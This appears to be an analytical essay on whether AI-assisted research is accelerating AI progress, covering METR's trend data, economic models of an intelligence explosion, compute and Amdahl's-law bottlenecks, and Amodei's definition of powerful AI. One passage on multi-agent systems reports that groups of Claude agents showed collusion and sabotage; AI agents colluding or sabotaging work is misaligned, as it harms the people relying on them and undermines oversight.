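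A one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with an otherwise unchanged pace, fits the public models fairly well, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at those models could see it that way. The unreleased models in METR's data make this less likely, because they continue to rise along the steeper line. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. That would mean progress did speed up, but by less than METR's main estimate. dprkay adds that some of the unreleased models may be early versions of public ones, which would make them less useful as separate evidence of a trend.

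The shift to reasoning models is harder to rule out. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by about a factor of two. Anthropic may have got the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

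This would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI's earlier speedup would already be part of the trend before October 2025. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. METR also believes AI accounts for most of the current speedup, which counts against the explanation, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that belief.

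A change in which company leads can also make an industry appear to speed up. Todd found in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was then growing at an eightfold annual rate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it. Similarly, the best available AI model can start improving faster when a company that improves its models faster takes the lead, even if no company has changed its own pace. This effect matters for a forecast about AI as a whole, but it cannot explain a speedup in Anthropic's own scores.

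Anthropic could have caused such a bend by starting to train more directly for the kinds of task in its index. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks show that benchmark gains do not carry over evenly to other work, but those tasks are too new to show whether judgment has improved faster or more slowly than before. Partly for this reason, METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

More time should help separate the effect of AI assistance from that of the shift to reasoning models. A late change in training methods should produce one bend followed by a new straight line. If AI is the main cause and keeps taking over more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. The AECI has only about a year of data since the bend, covering too few models to show which is happening.

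## Why improvements might compound, and what could stop them

Anthropic's "core conviction" makes most sense as a claim about a feedback loop in which better models help researchers work faster, and faster research produces better models. METR's judgment that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current speedup suggests that the loop has started. But a loop like this can also speed up research once and then fade. The outcome depends mainly on two things that nobody has measured well: how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and whether extra research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power.

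In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Anthropic's Jack Clark and Anton Korinek, use "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. They point out that this kind of feedback is not new, since engineers already design chips with software that runs on earlier chips. But AI may take over more of the work, and a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas a new generation of chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

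### Three kinds of growth

Suppose a company's models double in capability every six months. In two years they double four times, a 16-fold gain. If AI tools cut the doubling time once, to three months, growth is still steady, but the models double eight times, a 256-fold gain. If each doubling instead takes 76% as long as the one before, starting from six months, the models double 11 times, a gain of about 2,000-fold.

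After the first year, however, the company with the one-time speedup has had four doublings and the other has had two. A year of unusually fast progress, like Anthropic's, is therefore poor evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

In the third case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 25 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite, and treats a singularity as a sign that the formula stops working before the singularity is reached. The formula can still describe a long period of very fast growth.

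Ord also shows that a singularity is harder to reach than many economic models imply, because they treat improvement as continuous, but an AI model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below three months, at most eight generations fit into two years. Each might bring a far larger gain than the last, but eight finite gains cannot add up to the infinite growth a singularity requires. An intelligence explosion is therefore more likely to be growth that keeps accelerating without reaching a singularity.

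### How the loop works

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute (*C*) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (*A*). If a better algorithm doubles *A*, a company can train an equally good model with half the training compute. The growth rates of *C* and *A* add, so if training compute doubles once a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles twice a year, effective compute doubles three times a year.

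Algorithmic efficiency improves because researchers have ideas and test them. Ord describes a standard formula from the economist Charles Jones, which becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

where *L* is the amount of research labor and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well research scales with more people. It is less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1 and *L* stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles. A company without AI researchers has to keep hiring just to hold its pace.

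This changes if AI can do all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Economists usually compare *λ* and *β* as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds more labor than the next one requires, and progress speeds up. Progress is steady if *r* is exactly 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

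Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress. When progress is steady, the research workforce must be growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. If efficiency doubles 1.4 times for every doubling of the workforce, *r* is 1.4. Forethought, a research organization, made this kind of comparison and found that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. It concluded that full automation could lead to dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power.

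Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Using the averages (*λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01), they calculate that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1, where progress would fade. The average *λ* of 1.40 is also strange, because Ord's version of the formula caps *λ* at 1. A value above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If *λ* is really 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months rather than 17. If *β* stays at 1.01 instead, progress doesn't accelerate at all.

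Rising computing power may explain the high figure. Companies added researchers and compute at the same time, so a calculation that counts only researchers can credit them with gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but also give reasons the true *r* might be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and a more intelligent AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

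The formula also describes full automation, which no company has reached. Forethought treats reaching it as a separate event that would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The value of *r* then determines whether progress accelerates further or slows.

AI might start to drive acceleration even earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, presents a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research (METR, 2026). It defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point where AI can keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that productivity gains had not reached that threshold, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

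### What a doubled pace requires

In November, Cotra applied the same reasoning in reverse, starting from a doubled overall pace of progress and calculating how much faster researchers must be working.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. Let *c* be the growth rate of training compute and *a* the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. To double the total, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *x*, where

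*c* + *xa* = 2(*c* + *a*), so *x* = 2 + *c*/*a*

*x* is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To work out how much labor faster algorithmic progress would take, Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter about equally and uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, as Kwa did for code. If compute for experiments doesn't change, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor (2² to 3²).

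That is enough to start the faster pace but not to maintain it. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, and Anthropic cannot hire people quickly enough to compensate, so AI has to add more and more labor. Cotra guesses that after several months of rapid progress, the gain needed is about tenfold. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported, though both numbers are very rough. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is worth much more than giving every researcher a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

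*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, rather than a doubling. Under the same formulas, a 1.7-fold acceleration would take about 4 to 6 times as much labor, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

The answer depends heavily on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Cobb-Douglas sets *σ* to 1. A more general formula allows any positive value:

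research effort = (½*X*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*X* is compute for experiments and *L* is labor, both starting at 1. The table shows how much labor each speedup in algorithmic progress would require if *X* stayed at 1 and progress rose in proportion to research effort.

| How easily labor replaces compute | Algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
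| Easily (*σ* = 2.58) | 3.3× labor | 4.5× | 5.8× |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| Less easily (*σ* = 0.8) | 4.6× | 8.2× | 13.7× |
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, ten times the labor makes algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labor does not quite double it. If that row were accurate, AI could not have caused most of a doubling at Anthropic unless researchers also got more compute for their experiments. METR's attribution to AI is therefore evidence against labor being such a poor substitute for compute, although Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

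Under Cotra's assumption, the loop is also harder to sustain. If labor accounts for only half of research effort and compute for experiments is fixed, *r* has to exceed 2 rather than 1. All three central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are below 2. These numbers imply that AI could speed up research a great deal, but that progress would then slow unless companies kept adding compute. If they did, progress would settle at a new steady rate, probably faster than the old one.

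### Can labor replace experiments?

Fully automated research would have no shortage of labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, while a model uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models.

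These researchers would all need to test their ideas. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so many more ideas would not help much.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure *σ* from company behavior. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The paper's basic model, which used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, gave a *σ* of 2.58, high enough that a shortage of compute would not stop the loop.

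But they also tried a second model, which counts experiments at nearly the size of the best current AI models rather than raw compute. A company that trains ten times larger models needs ten times as much compute for each experiment. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help either, because they would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the main training run by the same proportion.

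For the second result, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although that is one of the quantities the model is supposed to explain. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The basic model has better data but doesn't account for the growing size of experiments.

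The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers don't have to test every idea at full scale. They already use small models to predict how large ones will behave, and AI could help them improve these predictions or choose more informative experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. They conclude that the evidence is mixed and that only more data from companies can settle the question.

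### Amdahl's law and the work left to people

Even with plenty of compute, work that AI cannot speed up limits the whole process. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days and is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed tenfold.

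Anthropic has already run into this problem. It reported in its June paper that human code review had become a new bottleneck because Claude was producing so much code. If a change took eight hours to write and one hour to review, for example, writing it eight times as fast would cut the total from nine hours to two, a 4.5-fold speedup, with review taking up half of that time.

Anthropic introduced an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai but missed the rest. Anthropic also has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue, so deciding what to work on is becoming another bottleneck.

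However, *p* can rise. If AI learns to do nine-tenths of the remaining human work, *p* goes from 90% to 99% and the maximum speedup from 10 to 100. Companies can also choose projects that need less human attention. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

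### Research judgment

The June paper addresses the objection that AI may automate everything except the most important part of research, knowing what to work on. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgment, Anthropic writes, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration".

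Amdahl's law makes this last claim doubtful. If people keep a fixed 5% of the original work, the speedup cannot exceed 20-fold. That would be enormous, but it would be a one-time gain spread over several years. For progress to keep accelerating beyond that, AI would also have to choose the direction, or people would have to get much faster at choosing it.

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that judgment matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a list of proofs, while AI companies mainly want a training method that works. AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that they can ask deep new questions, and Patel expects the persistence and broad knowledge they used to be even more valuable in AI research. Patel reports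 that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

This argument works well for questions with a clear measure of success, such as how to reach the same score with less compute. It is weaker where researchers have to decide what to measure, which the models in METR's November tests did badly. Small experiments can also mislead, so someone has to judge which results will hold in a model that is very expensive to train.

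### Chips, energy and training time

A feedback loop that works only through software would not need new chips, but total AI progress still depends on them. If compute and algorithms have contributed equally to past progress and training compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the overall pace. Anthropic's June paper lists chip production, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible limits.

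Running AI researchers also takes chips that are needed for experiments, training runs and paying customers. Todd found in spring 2026 that the price of renting compute had risen by 30% in four months, after falling by about 30% a year for a long time. Todd wasn't sure whether the rise was temporary or the start of a trend. A lasting rise would make each AI researcher more expensive to run, though it would also mean that its work had become more valuable.

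Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can be. Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It is unclear how far this approach can go.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and a year without an obvious bottleneck does not mean that *r* is above 1.

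### Anthropic's three scenarios

The June paper describes three possible futures. In the first, progress that looks exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve and stalls, perhaps because research judgment requires a new kind of model or because chips and energy run short. Today's AI would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has begun to level off.

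In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading, and imagines 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the work people still do at their old speed falls below 1% of the original total. Setting the direction would then have to involve much less work than it does for a research manager today.

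The third is full recursive self-improvement. The pace of progress would then depend on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. People would mostly oversee and check the work.

Researchers disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might produce AI better than any human expert. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of this happening before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their simple extrapolations puts this at the end of that year even if automation does not speed up progress any further. The date may therefore depend less on compounding than on the recent jump in pace.

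The second and third scenarios could look alike for some time, but one way to tell them apart is to see what speeds up progress. If hiring experienced researchers or clearing a backlog of human decisions still helps, people are still the limit. If more staff make no difference but more chips do, the company is close to the third scenario. As a stricter test, Lifland and colleagues ask whether a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

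Outsiders would need more data to apply such tests. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how spending divides among staff, experiments and AI labor. The spending data would allow a better estimate of *r*. Productivity figures alone could mislead, because AI has to add ever more labor just to sustain a faster pace. If Anthropic's researchers went from 10 to 30 times their old output and its models kept improving at the same rate, the extra labor would only be offsetting harder ideas or scarce compute.

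## The powerful AI described in "Machines of Loving Grace"

Anthropic argued that compounding progress would lead to "extremely powerful AI", which it described only by citing Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. By December 2026, AI had met part of the essay's definition. It had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and thousands of agents had worked together for days with little human help. There is much less evidence that AI outdoes the best people at writing, running experiments or ordinary computer work. In the essay, benefits such as defeating most diseases come five to ten years after AI meets the whole definition, so Anthropic's March prediction does not imply that they will arrive before March 2028.

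### An essay that leaves out the date

Amodei published the essay in October 2024, after years of talking mainly about AI's risks. He had focused on risks partly because he thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, and partly because AI companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. But he thought people also needed something to hope for, so he described how the world might look if everything went right. He called his descriptions guesses and hoped a group of experts would write a better version. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* ranks the essay among the most sophisticated and concrete accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well.

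The essay describes the years after powerful AI arrives and does not forecast when that will happen. Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, then set the question aside.

Amodei's definition has six parts, and he repeated it word for word in January 2026. The system may consist of several interacting models, so a team of agents can qualify even if no single agent does.

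### Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner

Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Some of these fields have no Nobel Prize, so the standard is roughly the best people in the world. Such a system can, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.

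AI can now prove unsolved theorems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, the million-dollar prize version of the problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is mathematically smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid can blow up under such a force.

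Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumors were already circulating about where the proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all allegations. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a similar result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and in November the two announced a stronger result. The dispute is about credit rather than correctness, but it affects how much originality to attribute to the model.

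Another proof that month came from computer science. For a square table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both combine the same products, but the permanent has no minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The conjecture VP ≠ VNP, open since the late 1970s, implies that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) covers the AI-written proofs that Anthropic and then OpenAI released.

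The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than either. It concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these inputs all lie in a strip of the plane, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they lie exactly on its middle line. Their position determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating their number is off by less than 1.1 million.

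The proof came soon after AI had failed to find one. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an October proof of a weaker version, in which the zeros only have to keep a fixed distance from the edges of the strip. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof, produced with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

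MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore strong evidence of superhuman mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that AI can direct research as well as the best mathematicians.

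The proof is also almost impossible to read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the Lean version has 17 million lines and that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version passed 250,000 pages. A great mathematician would normally also explain why a theorem is true. AI proofs do not have to be opaque, since human experts had already worked through the October proof.

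Software can't verify that a novel is good the way it can verify a proof, so to test Amodei's second example, readers would have to compare AI novels with those of the best living writers without knowing which were which. They would also have to agree on what makes a novel extremely good. The nearest evidence comes from METR's November tests, in which the models graded philosophical arguments poorly. That result is discouraging for AI, but it concerns a different skill.

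Results in other fields are promising but less conclusive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Programming is probably the field closest to mathematics in this respect, because tests can check much of the work. But Cognition's benchmark showed that even the best models still make code changes that maintainers would reject.

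### Computers, robots and laboratories

Powerful AI can also do everything a person can do remotely through text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Amodei's examples include ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. Its skill at all these tasks must exceed "that of the most capable humans in the world".

This is the strictest part of the definition because it has no exceptions, while the standard for intelligence covers only "most" relevant fields. Read literally, this part rules out any AI that is worse than the best person at even one kind of computer task.

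Agents already have most of these interfaces, but they are not yet better than the best people at all the tasks. They did badly at designing tests for METR and failed Irregular's hardest hacking challenges. But harder tests will always expose some failures, and many people who excel at their jobs would fail them too. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to the best specialists.

The definition requires the AI to control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, but not to have a body. According to Anthropic, its November models made "substantial progress" on robotics tests and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are good evidence of engineering ability, since a design that works on paper can still fail when built. But engineers can simulate most circuits accurately before building them, which they cannot do with a living cell.

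Besides designing experiments, an AI that directs a laboratory has to notice problems such as a contaminated sample, decide whether to repeat an experiment, and change the plan when a result makes no sense. Amodei stresses that he means a virtual biologist who performs, directs and improves nearly everything biologists do, not "merely a tool to analyze data." In Anthropic's study of scientists, data analysis was the most common use of Claude. AI was therefore not yet doing most of the job Amodei describes, though Claude may be capable of more, since people often give agents less freedom than they could handle.

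### Long tasks and millions of copies

The AI Amodei describes can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it on its own, asking questions when necessary, as a good employee would. He does not specify whether he means the time the AI would take or the time a person would take. Human time is the more sensible measure, because otherwise a model could fail to meet the description because it works quickly.

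Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had put the entire proof into a form a computer could check. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents did this in about 11 days in September 2026, working largely on their own. They wrote roughly 13 million lines of Lean.

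In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents had reproduced the formal proof, this time with general-purpose tools and a shared database. According to Anthropic's model announcement, this took 30 hours. If the "weeks" in the definition referred to the AI's own time, the slower September team would come closer to it than the much faster November team.

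OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it "largely autonomously". This is stronger evidence than the Fermat project, because no human proof existed for the agents to translate. But people chose the problem, and it had an exact statement. An employee usually gets a vaguer assignment, and the goal may change halfway through. Anthropic studied research and development work at the company, and Claude still did none of it entirely on its own.

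The definition also requires millions of copies that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of about 130 billion output tokens for the Navier–Stokes run. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second for each agent. By the usual rule of thumb of three words per four tokens, each agent wrote a 500-word page about every 16 seconds. Amodei estimated that the models of 2024 took 20 seconds, so they already met the speed requirement when he wrote it.

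The number of copies a company can run depends on its chips. Each agent produced about 3.5 million tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, enough for 2.8 million agents at that pace. This assumes that the unreleased model needs no more computing power per token than the models behind the estimate, and that OpenAI leaves no chips for its customers. Still, the estimate suggests that "millions" is about the right scale for a leading company in 2026.

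Cost would not necessarily rule this out. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million, which is expensive for one theorem but cheap compared with many large scientific projects.

Finally, the copies must be able to work on separate tasks or cooperate as people do. The Fermat teams show that agents can divide up a large project, though with some waste. If the "dozens" of agents in September were 50, they used about 13,000 agent-hours, while the 1,000 agents in November used 30,000. The comparison is rough because the models and tools differed, but using 20 times as many agents probably sped up the work by less than a factor of 20.

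In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic (2026) writes that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting equals with their own goals. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and even sabotage. A large proof suits agents because someone can split it into thousands of smaller theorems, each with an exact statement, but few human organizations can divide their work so neatly.

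### What more intelligence can and cannot speed up

Amodei argues that even a system that met the whole definition would not solve every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the view that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyze data.

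Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal return, the benefit of adding a little more of something, to decide between these extremes in a particular field. If an air force has 100 planes and 50 pilots, extra pilots are extremely useful, but if it has 50 planes and 100 pilots, extra pilots are nearly useless. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how quickly.

He lists five things that can limit the answer:

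- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so a tiny error in measurement ruins a long-range prediction no matter how clever the forecaster is.
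- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy.

Over time, intelligence can work around some of these limits. A biologist who must test a drug on animals today might invent a cell culture that gives the same result sooner. Particle physicists might get their data from a better accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other factors to limit powerful AI heavily at first and less later, although physical laws will always constrain it.

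Narayanan's objection about AI's spread through the economy also applies to its development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to drive in real traffic to encounter the failures they can learn from. That takes time, and many people do not want to be test subjects. Amodei includes both problems in his list, but he expects AI to get around such limits faster than Narayanan does.

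Under this framework, compounding AI progress also contributes less to the benefits the essay describes. Amodei thought AI would probably help build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine, because other factors would eventually limit what the extra intelligence could do. AI research could therefore speed up enormously while medicine sped up much less.

### The compressed 21st century

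Amodei examines biology most closely. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure living things or change them precisely, drives more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with a much larger number of talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which points to skill rather than luck or slow experiments. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realized for another 25 years that it could edit genes in general. The successful projects were often small and unpromising at first, so money was probably not the main obstacle.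 Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

These arguments are plausible but rely on hindsight. An idea can look obvious once someone has shown it works, and nobody counts the small, unpromising projects that failed. The same people may also make several discoveries because the first one brings them money, students and attention.

If AI speeds up biology tenfold, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". A tenfold rise in major discoveries would not achieve this alone. If they account for half of all progress and the rest continues at its old pace, total progress speeds up only 5.5-fold (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), and the same progress takes 9 to 18 years. Amodei's figure holds only if the other half speeds up too. He believes it would, because most other progress in biology and medicine follows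 from the major discoveries.

Amodei is open to the idea that AI could bring a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very skeptical that it could bring a hundred years of progress in one, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a treatment takes four rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and based on the results of the one before, adding researchers cannot shorten the work to less than two years. With enough laboratories, though, they could develop a thousand such treatments in that time.

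Amodei expects this period to bring prevention and treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. He warns that the list will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. He thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible, so he expects AI to achieve more than a century of progress at the old rate would, and in less time.

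The five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. If that happened in March 2028, at the end of the period Anthropic's prediction covers, the compressed century would finish between 2033 and 2038. Cancer deaths could follow their old trend for those two years without contradicting the prediction. Someone could reject the medical forecasts and still accept the March 2026 prediction, or the reverse.

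The other four areas of the essay follow the same pattern, but Amodei is less confident about most of them. In neuroscience, he expects AI to cure or prevent most mental illness. He hopes it could help poor countries grow by as much as 20% a year, but calls this a dream scenario because intelligence can't easily fix corruption and weak institutions. In politics, he sees no strong reason to think AI will favor peace or democracy by itself, so he wants democracies to gain a lead and then share the benefits with countries that support them. On work, he expects people to stay economically useful for a while by doing what AI still does poorly, but thinks society will eventually need a new economic system. He believes people will still find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, even if AI could do the projects better.

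Some commenters on the forum LessWrong found Amodei's essay too cautious, objecting that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people for five to ten years. One argued that powerful AI could put more thought into a problem than all of civilization ever has, so nobody can rule out a way around the limits Amodei describes. An Anthropic employee replied that people probably don't want the world to change that fast, but still gave far more radical technologies, such as molecular machines, a 30% to 40% chance of arriving in those years.

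### Can medicine move that fast?

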